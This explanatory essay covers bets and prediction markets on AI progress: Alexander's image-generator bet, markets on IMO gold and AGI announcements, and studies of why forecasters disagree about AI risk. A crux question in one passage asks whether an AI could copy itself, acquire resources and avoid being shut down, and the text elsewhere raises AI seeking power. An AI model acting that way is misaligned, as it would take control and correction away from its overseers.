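In June 2022, Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon follow complicated instructions. OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, which could draw most of the things a prompt mentioned but often combined them wrongly. If asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most of these problems. Vitor thought they arose because the generators had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving them might require solving AI as a whole.

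They agreed to run a test on 1 June 2025, using the best image model either of them could access. Alexander could choose the model. They would give it five prompts and generate ten images for each. He would win if, for at least three of the prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. If they disagreed about the images, the writer Gwern would judge.

These terms left a lot of room for luck. If a model draws a scene correctly only one time in ten, it has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of getting it right at least once in ten attempts. If that is true of all five prompts, the model has a 77% chance of passing at least three. Vitor, who doubted that AI could understand a prompt, could therefore lose the bet to a model that failed nine times out of ten.

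In September 2022, Alexander declared victory in the Astral Codex Ten post *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. By his count, Google's Imagen had passed three prompts. Another Google model, PARTI, had passed two and drawn a third scene correctly on the eleventh attempt, one more than the bet allowed. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so Alexander had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. He accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer, arguing that the substitution had made the prompt harder.

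Many readers thought Alexander was being too generous. Edwin Chen of Surge, a company that labels data for AI developers, had his professional team grade the pictures, and they passed only the cat in the top hat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until June 2025.

The table shows how the five prompts fared, based on Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, from July 2025.

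| Prompt | Imagen, Sept. 2022 (Alexander) | Same images (Surge) | DALL-E 3, Jan. 2024 (Surge) | Imagen 3, Dec. 2024 (Alexander) | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 (Alexander and Gwern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
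| Digital art: child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The January 2024 test also settled a forecasting contest question on whether AI would win the bet by the end of 2023. Forecasters had given this a 62% chance, and some were furious when Chen passed only two prompts. The forecasters had to predict both how good the models would get and how strict Chen would be, but they seem to have thought much more about the models.

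By December 2024 Alexander thought Imagen 3 had passed three prompts. He couldn't reach Chen to confirm this, and decided to let the bet run its full length. That was fairer to Vitor, because the original terms called for one test on one day. Each early test gave Alexander another chance to win, but a failed test couldn't settle the bet in Vitor's favor.

On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT 4o drew all five scenes correctly at the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander needed only three correct scenes, so he would have won even under a stricter ruling on the ball.

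Alexander treated the result as evidence that there is no fundamental difference between pattern-matching and understanding. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the specifics but disputed that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. Alexander had also tried a much longer prompt, in which the fox held a basketball and read a newspaper with a raven on its shoulder, and 4o didn't get it quite right. None of this affected who owed the $100, because Gwern only had to rule on five prompts.

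### One gold medal, several contracts

OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their gold-medal scores at the 2025 IMO within two days of each other. Several markets on whether an AI would win gold there resolved differently, despite being based on the same results.

| Market | What counted | How the July results fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, on the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet | Either man acknowledges that an AI has done it | Christiano acknowledged it, and Yes won |
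| Manifold, on the 2025 contest | Reliable reports of a gold-medal score within a month | Both results appear to qualify |
| Manifold, on publicly accessible AI | People outside the developer can run the AI | The winning models weren't public, and No won |
| Polymarket | Gold, with two prize organisers as sources | In the last recorded trades, No cost 99.9 cents |
| Kalshi | Gold, with two named sources | The medal condition seemed met, but confirmation was uncertain |

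Before the contest, a trader on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* noticed that real-money markets stood at about 30%, compared with 70% on Manifold. If the markets had covered the same event, and if mana, Manifold's play money, could be exchanged for dollars, anyone could have bought Yes for 30 cents on one site and No for 30 cents on the other and been sure of receiving a dollar. Another trader replied that the real-money markets were probably about open-source AI. In that case both prices could be right, and together they would imply a 40% chance that an AI would win gold but no open-source AI would, which is what happened.

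The Polymarket contract was easy to misread. Under its first sentence, reproduced by Struct, Yes would win if "any AI" got a gold medal at the olympiad by the end of 2025. The contract then named two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO prize, a competition for AI developers funded by the trading firm XTX Markets. Yes would win if either source showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize. But the Grand Challenge required developers to publish their AI before the contest, and OpenAI's model was an unreleased experiment.

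About $1 million had been traded on this contract by 929 traders. Yes last traded at 0.1 cents, so hardly anyone still expected the July results to count. Someone who had read only the first sentence and bought Yes at 30 cents would have been right about the olympiad but apparently lost the bet.

Polymarket used the same wording and the same two sources for its 2026 contract. In June 2026, according to Struct, Yes was trading at 82 cents, though only 99 people had traded the contract. Those buying Yes may have expected one of the sources to recognise a winner this time, or repeated the earlier buyers' mistake.

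Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, where Yes cost 30 cents in the spring of 2025, had a similar problem. The contract would pay if an AI won gold before 2026, but the outcome was to be verified using the IMO Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets as sources. A buyer could argue that the medal was enough and the sources only confirmed it, while a seller could argue that nothing was owed without their confirmation.

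The Manifold market tied to Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, rather than on the award of a prize. In the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems if it had never seen them. One thought this would settle the bet, at least in spirit. Another, who had just put 10,000 mana on No, quoted the condition that the AI had to exist before the contest. Christiano replied that he would judge only by the 2025 olympiad.

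He later wrote out in detail when he would concede, in a long comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. His main conditions were:

- Someone credibly announces that an AI built before 15 July 2025 has fully solved enough problems for gold. Partial credit doesn't count.
- The AI takes no more than 4.5 hours for each day's problems.
- It can write many draft proofs but has to choose one for grading.
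- Its developers can't run a hundred separate full attempts and report the best one.
- Christiano accepts the developers' own grading if it looks defensible.

He also said how he would handle missing information. If developers published the time spent on each solved problem but not on failed attempts, he would assume that the AI had divided its remaining time equally among the failed attempts. If they published no times and wouldn't clarify, and the system seemed to benefit from a lot of computing, he would assume that it had taken too long. If the grading was too uncertain to defend a claim of gold, he would settle at his own probability that the AI had earned it, rather than at yes or no.

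OpenAI's claim came four days after Christiano's cut-off date. It could have caused a dispute because the company had organised its own grading, but his rules allowed this. The score also did not depend on partial credit, since it came from five complete solutions. Even so, Manifold's page lists the market as resolved on 9 December, almost five months after the announcements.

Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved No on 29 July. Its creator had set a fairly lenient standard for access, requiring only that some outsiders could run the AI and produce the solutions. On a similar market, Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, traders discussed an attempt to get an existing model to solve the problems. One trader, who admitted to having an interest in the outcome, pointed out that the researchers had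 given small hints on two problems and didn't seem to mention time limits. The trader also thought the attempt should be disqualified because nobody had published the scaffolding (the prompts and software that guided the model) before the contest.

### Has anyone announced AGI?

Greg Brockman's remark "welcome to the AGI era" in September 2026 raised the same kind of question for contracts on whether AGI will be announced. It is unclear whether anyone has tried to use his remark to settle one of these contracts. The table compares three kinds of statement with the contracts' wording.

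| Statement | Kalshi, any company | Kalshi, OpenAI | Polymarket, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Welcome to the AGI era" | Not an explicit claim to have achieved AGI | Probably too vague | Probably too vague |
| An executive personally believes that AGI has been reached | Doubtful, since the company hasn't claimed it | Depends on whether the executive speaks for OpenAI | The speaker may be an official representative, but a belief may not be an announcement |
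| OpenAI states that it has achieved AGI | Counts | Counts | Counts, with credible reporting |

Brockman's greeting falls in the first row. It suggests that AGI exists, but a company could use the phrase for a period when AGI is only close. The contract on any company handles this ambiguity best because it requires an explicit claim.

It is harder to decide whether a statement of personal belief counts as a company announcement. A company president is normally an official representative, and many readers would take the president's stated belief as the company's view. But people also give opinions in interviews without announcing anything, and they often add "personally" to make that clear. Kalshi's one-sentence rule for OpenAI is little help in telling the two apart, so the exchange would have to decide. On Polymarket, the token holders would decide if traders disputed two proposals in a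 row.

The $750 bond won't always stop a trader from proposing Yes too early. Suppose a trader holds 5,000 Yes contracts trading at 15 cents, worth $750 in total. If the trader proposes Yes and the proposal is accepted, the contracts pay $5,000, a gain of $4,250. If it is rejected as too early, the trader loses the bond but keeps the contracts. Assuming their price doesn't change, the attempt breaks even at a 15% chance of success. A trader could easily think an ambiguous remark from a company president offers at least that chance.

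A No ruling would end the market and make the Yes contracts worthless, but a ruling of "too early" leaves it open, so traders who bet on Yes can try again after the next interview. They could make many attempts before the deadline, and those who bet on No would lose if any one of them succeeded.

### Judging one's own bet

Alexander passed Imagen on three prompts, while Surge's evaluators, judging the same images, passed it on one. He published the pictures and explained every decision, so there is no reason to suspect dishonesty, but he resolved each doubt in his own favour, as most people would. Caplan will have to guard against the same temptation, because he judges whether Karnofsky has won their bet on world growth.

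Christiano also judged his own bet, and ruled against himself. Outsiders should give such a ruling more weight than one in the bettor's own favor. Suppose bettors concede 5% of the time when they have won and 60% of the time when they have lost, and otherwise claim victory. A concession then multiplies the odds that the bettor lost by 0.60/0.05, or 12, while a claim of victory multiplies the odds that the bettor won by only 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4.

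The rule for settling the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was riskier than Christiano's conduct made it look. One trader complained that it was biased towards Yes, since only one of Christiano and Yudkowsky had to say so. If each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly accepting a doubtful result, the chance that at least one would do so was 36%. Requiring both to accept it would have cut the chance of a wrong Yes to 4%. In effect, the rule also let Yudkowsky decide the market by declaring that he had won his own bet.

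If both sides must agree on the result, the loser can block it. Bettors usually solve this by settling the bet themselves if they agree and bringing in a judge if they don't, as Alexander and Vitor did. The judge doesn't have to be an expert on AI, but shouldn't hold contracts on the outcome or have argued for one side in public.

### Conceding early and refusing to pay

A bettor sometimes becomes almost certain of losing long before the deadline. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet on longer AI timelines. They would win if at most one of a list of milestones was reached by the end of 2025. While the bet was still open, Barnett wrote on the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that they would very likely lose. He blamed overly long timelines and a failure to extrapolate existing trends. His main remaining hope was that people would stop publishing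 results on the benchmarks.

Such an admission is useful to onlookers because they learn before the deadline that a forecaster has changed his mind. But it doesn't settle the bet, and Barnett was right to keep the two separate. If the milestones had gone unmet for a silly reason, he and Besiroglu would still have won under the bet's terms.

Two bettors who want to end a bet early can settle it for its expected value. Suppose Ben owes Ana $400 if a milestone is reached, and Ana owes Ben $100 if it isn't. If both now think the milestone is 90% likely, a fair payment from Ben is 0.9 × $400 − 0.1 × $100 = $350. Ana gives up $50 of possible winnings but no longer has to worry about whether Ben will be able to pay. If they disagree about the probability, they can still settle as long as Ana would accept less than Ben is willing to pay.

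However, Alexander's experience in 2022 shows the risk of settling too quickly. If Vitor had conceded in September, he would have lost because of pictures that independent evaluators mostly rejected. He had nothing to gain from conceding then, and models might have stopped improving for three years.

Refusing to pay is mostly a problem for private bets, because a winning contract on Polymarket can be redeemed for $1 whether or not the losers accept the ruling. The loser of a private bet can delay, disappear or dispute the result indefinitely. Alexander ended his victory post by asking Vitor to email him about the $100, and a blogger has few other ways to collect a small debt from a commenter.

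It helps to get the judge's ruling before asking for the money, because a loser who then refuses to pay can no longer present this as a disagreement about the facts. The winner can then publish the terms, the ruling and the unpaid amount. This may not recover the money, especially from someone who uses a pseudonym, but it warns others who might bet with the loser. It also keeps a record of whose forecast was right, even if the bet is never paid.

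### What to do before the result is in

Christiano's method is the best one to copy in these cases. He described the results that might cause disputes, said how he would rule on each, and published this before he knew the outcome. A named judge could do the same. Before an image test, the judge could grade a few sample pictures so that both sides see how strict the grading will be. The terms should also state how many attempts are allowed and whether a successful early test ends the bet.

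Anyone trading a contract with a named source should read that source's rules. The important condition in the Polymarket olympiad contract was on the Grand Challenge's website. If the rules and the headline seem to conflict, a trader can ask the exchange for clarification before buying, or stay out. Someone who thinks a milestone is 80% likely, but that the contract has only a 60% chance of counting it if it happens, shouldn't pay more than 48 cents for Yes.

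If a bet depends on an announcement of AGI, bettors should write down an example of a sentence that would count and one that wouldn't, list whose statements count, and say whether a later retraction changes the result. For a $100 bet, much of this isn't worth the effort, and a judge whom both sides trust is enough, preferably with a substitute in case the first is unavailable when the bet ends.

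## Why opposed bettors keep their views

People can settle a bet and still disagree about the question behind it, as happened with the bet on image generators. In theory, though, two rational people who start from the same beliefs should come to agree without a bet, just by telling each other their probabilities.

### Agreeing to disagree

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that two people with the same priors must assign the same probability to an event if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. A prior is the probability someone assigns before seeing any evidence. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

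Aumann's example is a coin with an unknown bias. Suppose Ana and Ben start out thinking every bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. Ana gets heads, so she puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Ben gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knew how many times the other had tossed the coin, Ana couldn't tell whether Ben's 1/3 came from one toss or four. They might not agree at once, but they would eventually agree if they kept announcing their revised probabilities.

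Milgrom and Stokey applied this reasoning to trading in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). One of their examples can be read as a bet on an AI milestone. A confidential test has five possible results, and the table shows how 100 equally likely cases are divided among them.

| Test result | Milestone reached | Milestone missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
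| 4 | 15 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |

Ana can find out only whether the result is "1 or 2", "3 or 4", or 5. Ben can find out only whether it is 1, "2 or 3", or "4 or 5". Both know these rules. The result is 3, so Ana sees "3 or 4" and thinks the milestone two-thirds likely, while Ben sees "2 or 3" and thinks it one-third likely. An even-odds bet looks good to both of them until they consider why the other would accept:

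1. Ben would refuse if he saw a 1, because the milestone would then be 80% likely.
2. If Ana saw "1 or 2" and Ben accepted, she could therefore infer that the result was 2, which is bad for her, so she would refuse. She would also refuse if she saw a 5.
3. If Ben saw "4 or 5" and Ana accepted, he could infer that the result was 4, which is bad for him, so he would refuse.
4. Ana has seen "3 or 4", so if Ben accepts, the result must be 3, and the milestone is a coin toss.

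Ben can reach the same conclusion, and if both dislike risk even slightly, neither will bet. Milgrom and Stokey say a colleague called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's line about not joining any club that would accept him.

Milgrom and Stokey assume that traders are risk-averse, have already made every trade they wanted on the basis of their priors, agree on how to interpret new information, and know that everyone is willing to trade. Under these assumptions, private information can't lead to any further trade, even if the traders' priors differ. Two people with different priors can still make a first bet.

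In bets on AI catastrophe, Aumann's assumption that both people start from the same beliefs is the one that most clearly fails. Caplan and Yudkowsky have argued in public for years, and neither is likely to be holding back a decisive fact. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted on Econlib, call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows", but when Caplan or Yudkowsky hears the other's probability, he mostly learns about the other's starting point. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* also calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and says it can be hard to make people's honest probabilities common knowledge.

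Aumann noticed that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. He thought this might be evidence that rational people can have different priors. But it wasn't conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of a systematic bias.

### How far one piece of evidence moves each side

Suppose Ana gives AI catastrophe a 50% chance and Ben gives it 0.1%. Then something happens that both consider twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each should double their odds:

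- Ana: 1:1 becomes 2:1, so 50% becomes 67%
- Ben: 1:999 becomes 2:999, so 0.1% becomes 0.2%

Ana and Ben have both updated correctly, by one bit each. But Ana has moved 17 percentage points and Ben a tenth of a point, so an onlooker might well think Ben stubborn. The evidence has also widened the gap between their probabilities, and more evidence like it would keep widening the gap for a while.

| Independent pieces of such evidence | Ana | Ben | Gap in points |
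|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 50 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.2% | 66 |
| 5 | 97% | 3.1% | 94 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 50.6% | 49 |
| 15 | Over 99.99% | 97% | 3 |

Evidence against a catastrophe would bring Ana's and Ben's estimates together much faster. Five pieces of evidence, each half as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, would lower Ana's estimate from 50% to 3%, while Ben's would barely change because it is already close to zero.

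Such evidence is rare, however, because a few years without a catastrophe should change a bettor's probability only slightly. Suppose Ana's 50% is her probability of a catastrophe by 2045, and only 5 of those 50 percentage points fall before 2030. If no catastrophe has happened by 2030, she should lower her probability to 45/95, or about 47%.

### Disagreeing about what the evidence means

So far Ana and Ben have agreed on what each event means. People who know how likely each observation is under each hypothesis will eventually agree if they see endless evidence. But *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that even a vanishingly small uncertainty about those likelihoods can leave them disagreeing substantially, however much evidence they see.

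In an invented example, Ana and Ben both start by giving AI catastrophe a 50% chance. Over several years, developers publish thousands of safety tests, and 30% of them catch a model misbehaving. Ana thinks a 30% rate is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. Ben thinks the reverse, because he takes the rate as a sign that developers find problems early. Once they know the rate, Ana's estimate is 75% and Ben's is 25%. Another thousand tests with the same rate won't change either estimate. To find out who is reading the tests correctly, they would need to know what rates tend to come before an AI catastrophe, and there is no sample of AI catastrophes to check.

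Acemoglu and colleagues also worked out when a little uncertainty causes only a little disagreement, so it doesn't always keep people apart.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought the two sides together to see whether they would converge. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about short-term developments in AI, some of which came sooner than either group expected.

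In July 2023, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk, and that a couple of months split with a dozen other questions wasn't long enough to absorb them. The institute had already run a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study, recommended many of this group.

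The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Karnofsky. Over eight weeks, participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks they also had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side, during which each had to summarise the other's view. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, left fewer than a million people alive or almost no economy.

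| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
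| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the two groups' forecasts narrowed by a fifth in percentage points, from 24.9 to 19.9. In bits, which compare the groups' odds, it narrowed only from 8.4 to 7.7. The discussions didn't cause all of this narrowing. GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to react, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the policy response.

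Alexander's explanation doesn't fit this result well, because each group could summarise the other's arguments. A longer study might have found larger changes in view, but each sceptic had already spent two working weeks on the question.

The two groups were much closer on the distant future. The sceptics gave AI a 30% chance of causing severe harm within 1,000 years, which included extinction or a large fall in population or well-being. Some of them regarded even a 1% risk of catastrophe as high. They count as optimists under the definitions used for bets, mainly because they expect any disaster to come much later or to stop short of extinction.

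### The best crux they could find

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change at least one side's view of catastrophe. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, mostly for questions that would have an answer by 2030.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would worry more if an AI were shown to have these abilities. If no such finding came, the concerned group would worry less. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 points on average, about 5%.

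Probability theory makes strong cruxes hard to find. Suppose Ana puts catastrophe at 25% and Ben at 1%, and both think METR has a 20% chance of making the finding:

- If it does, Ana moves to 41% and Ben to 3%, a gap of 38 points.
- If it doesn't, Ana moves to 21% and Ben to 0.5%, a gap of 20.5 points.

The average gap is 0.2 × 38 + 0.8 × 20.5 = 24 points, the same as before. This happens with other numbers too, because someone with consistent beliefs can't expect their own probability to rise or fall on average. So if two people agree on how likely each answer to a crux is, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer.

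Now suppose Ana thinks the finding is 80% likely, and would move her forecast to 30% if it came and 5% if it didn't. Ben's forecasts are the same as before. The gap between their forecasts will be 27 points if the finding comes and 4.5 if it doesn't. Ana expects an average gap of 22.5 points and Ben expects 9, because each expects only the other's forecast to change on average.

People's views can converge only if they have a near-term disagreement, for the same reason that they need one to bet. If a pessimist and an optimist search for months without finding anything to bet on, they have little reason to expect their views to converge in the next few years.

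Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects, the subjects people most often bet on, would change participants' views of catastrophe relatively little. The concerned group gave more weight to progress in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, while the sceptics gave more weight to lethal technologies and signs that AI was seeking power. In many cases, then, answering one side's main question wouldn't change the other side's view.

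### The same AI, different economies

People also disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave their ordinary forecasts and also forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and matches them on cost and reliability.

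The table shows median forecasts of yearly US growth for 2045–49.

| Group | Ordinary forecast | With rapid AI progress by 2030 | Range with rapid progress (10th–90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

AI experts' and economists' forecasts of annual economic growth thus differ by 1.8 percentage points even when both groups assume the same AI progress. Over twenty years, the economy would grow 2.8-fold at the AI experts' rate and double at the economists'. Neither rate is close to the 15% growth in a year that MacAskill needs to win his bet with Moll.

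Differences within each group were larger than differences between groups. Karger and colleagues found that about 84% of the variation in economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–29 came from individual economists' own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen for only 0.3%. This suggests that the economists disagreed more about economics than about AI, contrary to the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters disagree mainly about AI.

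The economists gave several reasons for expecting modest growth even with very capable AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some pointed to the decades that electrification and computers took to raise productivity, and others to ageing populations, trade wars and the time it takes to build power plants. Some of the respondents who expected the fastest growth doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant measure in a radically changed world, which is a problem for anyone who has bet on GDP.

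Some of the disagreement about economics in the survey could really be about capabilities, because two people who both assume rapid progress may still picture different AI. The survey form displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to them. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it, and people with the most extreme expectations may be missing. Despite these weaknesses, an economist could lose every capabilities bet up to 2030 and still take Moll's side of the growth bet without contradiction.

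### Comparing the explanations

Different priors seem to explain most of the dispute about catastrophe. In the 2023 study, the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. A few years of benchmark results can't show which starting point is better. Both sides also expect similar results, so neither has much reason to change its mind.

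Fast progress in capabilities is also weaker evidence against the sceptics than the winners of capabilities bets might hope. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group did. If such AI arrives in 2030, sceptics may have to admit they were wrong about the date, but they never based their optimism on AI staying weak. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about discussions of AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the disagreements into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A benchmark bet can settle a factual disagreement, but not a causal one, such as whether a very capable AI would try to take power.

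It is harder to tell how often people reinterpret results after the fact. Someone who loses a bet and then says the benchmark never mattered may be making excuses, or may have thought so all along. Aumann mentions the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information that they find unpleasant or that conflicts with what they already think. In the 2023 study, participants wrote down what they would believe if a crux came true, so researchers can later compare their reactions with what they wrote. Few bettors have recorded this in advance, though Christiano did before the IMO.

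Reputation presumably makes it harder to back down from a public bet, but it doesn't explain the 2023 result well. The published report refers to participants by aliases, so outsiders couldn't see who had backed down. For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030, which is the closest evidence for social pressure. Participants might want to fit in, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new information.

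### People who did change their minds

Some of the concerned participants in the 2023 study changed their forecasts. One went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, and another changed theirs after learning more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A third went from 60% to 30%, partly because public concern had made it more likely that governments or companies would slow AI research, but was still a pessimist by any ordinary standard.

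Lowering a probability from 60% to 30% divides the odds by 3.5. A sceptic at 0.1% who raised their odds by the same factor would end up at 0.35%, and hardly anyone would call that a change of mind. Counting converts is therefore an unfair way to compare how open-minded the two sides are.

Scholars in other fields who ran a joint test with an opponent have reported similar results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of them said that beliefs had changed, 24% said that they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group kept their theory but learned when it worked and when their opponent's did.

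People seem more willing to change their minds about timelines. Barnett changed his while his bet was still open. Karger and colleagues compared their respondents with an expert panel surveyed in February 2026, near the end of their study. The panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, which may mean that experts' timelines were getting shorter, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

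## The record of settled bets and what it shows about calibration

Even if argument seldom changes people's minds about AI, an onlooker might learn from past bets whose forecasts to trust. The table lists well-known public bets and names first the side that expects the statement to come true. For prepaid bets on catastrophe, the implied probability assumes that the optimist could have earned a 5% real return elsewhere.

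| Agreed | Parties | Statement | Implied probability | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | McCarthy, Michie and others v. Levy | A program beats Levy at chess by 1978 | 50%, apparently | False, Levy won |
| 2002 | Kurzweil v. Kapor | A machine passes their Turing test by 2029 | 50% | Open |
| 2017 | Yudkowsky v. Caplan | AI ends the world before 2030 | 6% | Open |
| 2021–22 | Yudkowsky v. Christiano | AI wins IMO gold by 2025 | No odds (forecasts 16% and 8%) | True, July 2025 |
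| 2022 | Tomás B. v. Barnett and Besiroglu | At least two of seven milestones by 2026 | 50% | Conceded in 2023 |
| 2022 | Helm-Burger v. Barnett and Besiroglu | The same by 2030 | 75% | Conceded in 2023 |
| 2022 | Alexander v. Vitor | AI draws three of five complicated scenes by June 2025 | 50%, apparently | True |
| 2023 | Barnett v. Caplan | AI gets an A on five of six exams by January 2029 | 50% (67% after interest) | Open |
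| 2023 | A forum user v. Vassar | AI wins IMO gold by 2026 | 50% | True, July 2025 |
| 2023 | Barnett v. Sanders, and v. Caplan | World output rises 30% in a year by 2043 (or energy use, with Sanders) | 20% | Open |
| 2024 | Colbourn v. Grilo | Humanity is gone by the end of 2027 | 40% | Open |
| 2024 | Brundage v. Marcus | AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | 91% | Open |
| 2024–26 | Karnofsky v. Caplan | World output quadruples or halves by the end of 2044 | 17% | Open |
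| 2025 | Ellen v. Abramovitch | AI companies' revenue collapses by the end of 2026 | 17% | Can no longer come true |
| 2025 | Manheim v. Grilo | US unemployment averages over 8% in 2027 | 33% | Open |
| 2026 | Colbourn v. Caplan | The world ends before 2030 | 40% | Open |
| 2026 | MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen v. Moll and Ho | US output per person rises 15% in a year by the end of 2033 | 20% | Open |

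Seven of these rows are settled or effectively settled. Six concern capabilities, and the fast side won five of those. But the five wins overlap a great deal. Two are about the same olympiad gold medal, which is also one of the seven milestones in two others. Only the bet on image generators is unrelated to the olympiad.

### A chess master's four bets

The slow side's one win on capabilities is also the oldest bet. In August 1968 David Levy, the reigning Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, in a game at a conference party in Edinburgh. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) recounts what followed. McCarthy thought a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet him £500 that he was wrong. Their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side. Two more AI researchers, Seymour Papert and Edward Kozdrowicki, joined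 later, which more than doubled the stakes.

In the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy says he saw no point in a formal match until 1977, when a program called CHESS 4.5 began to do well. He played its successor, CHESS 4.7, in Toronto in 1978 and won by 3.5 to 1.5, the score given in Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*.

Three of the four losers in the first famous AI bet paid promptly. The Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* reprints a letter of February 1979 in which Levy says the fourth, Kozdrowicki, had refused to respond positively to several phone calls and letters. Kozdrowicki had therefore still not paid half a year later, even though all four losers were known professionals betting under their own names.

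Levy won a second, five-year bet by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984, but Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989. McCarthy had been right that a program would beat Levy, but it took 21 years instead of ten. Levy's own forecast was very good. In 1973 he wrote that he would win in 1978 and would still win if the bet ran for ten more years. Levy won the 1978 bet fairly, but anyone who took the result as evidence that computers would never master chess would have been wrong.

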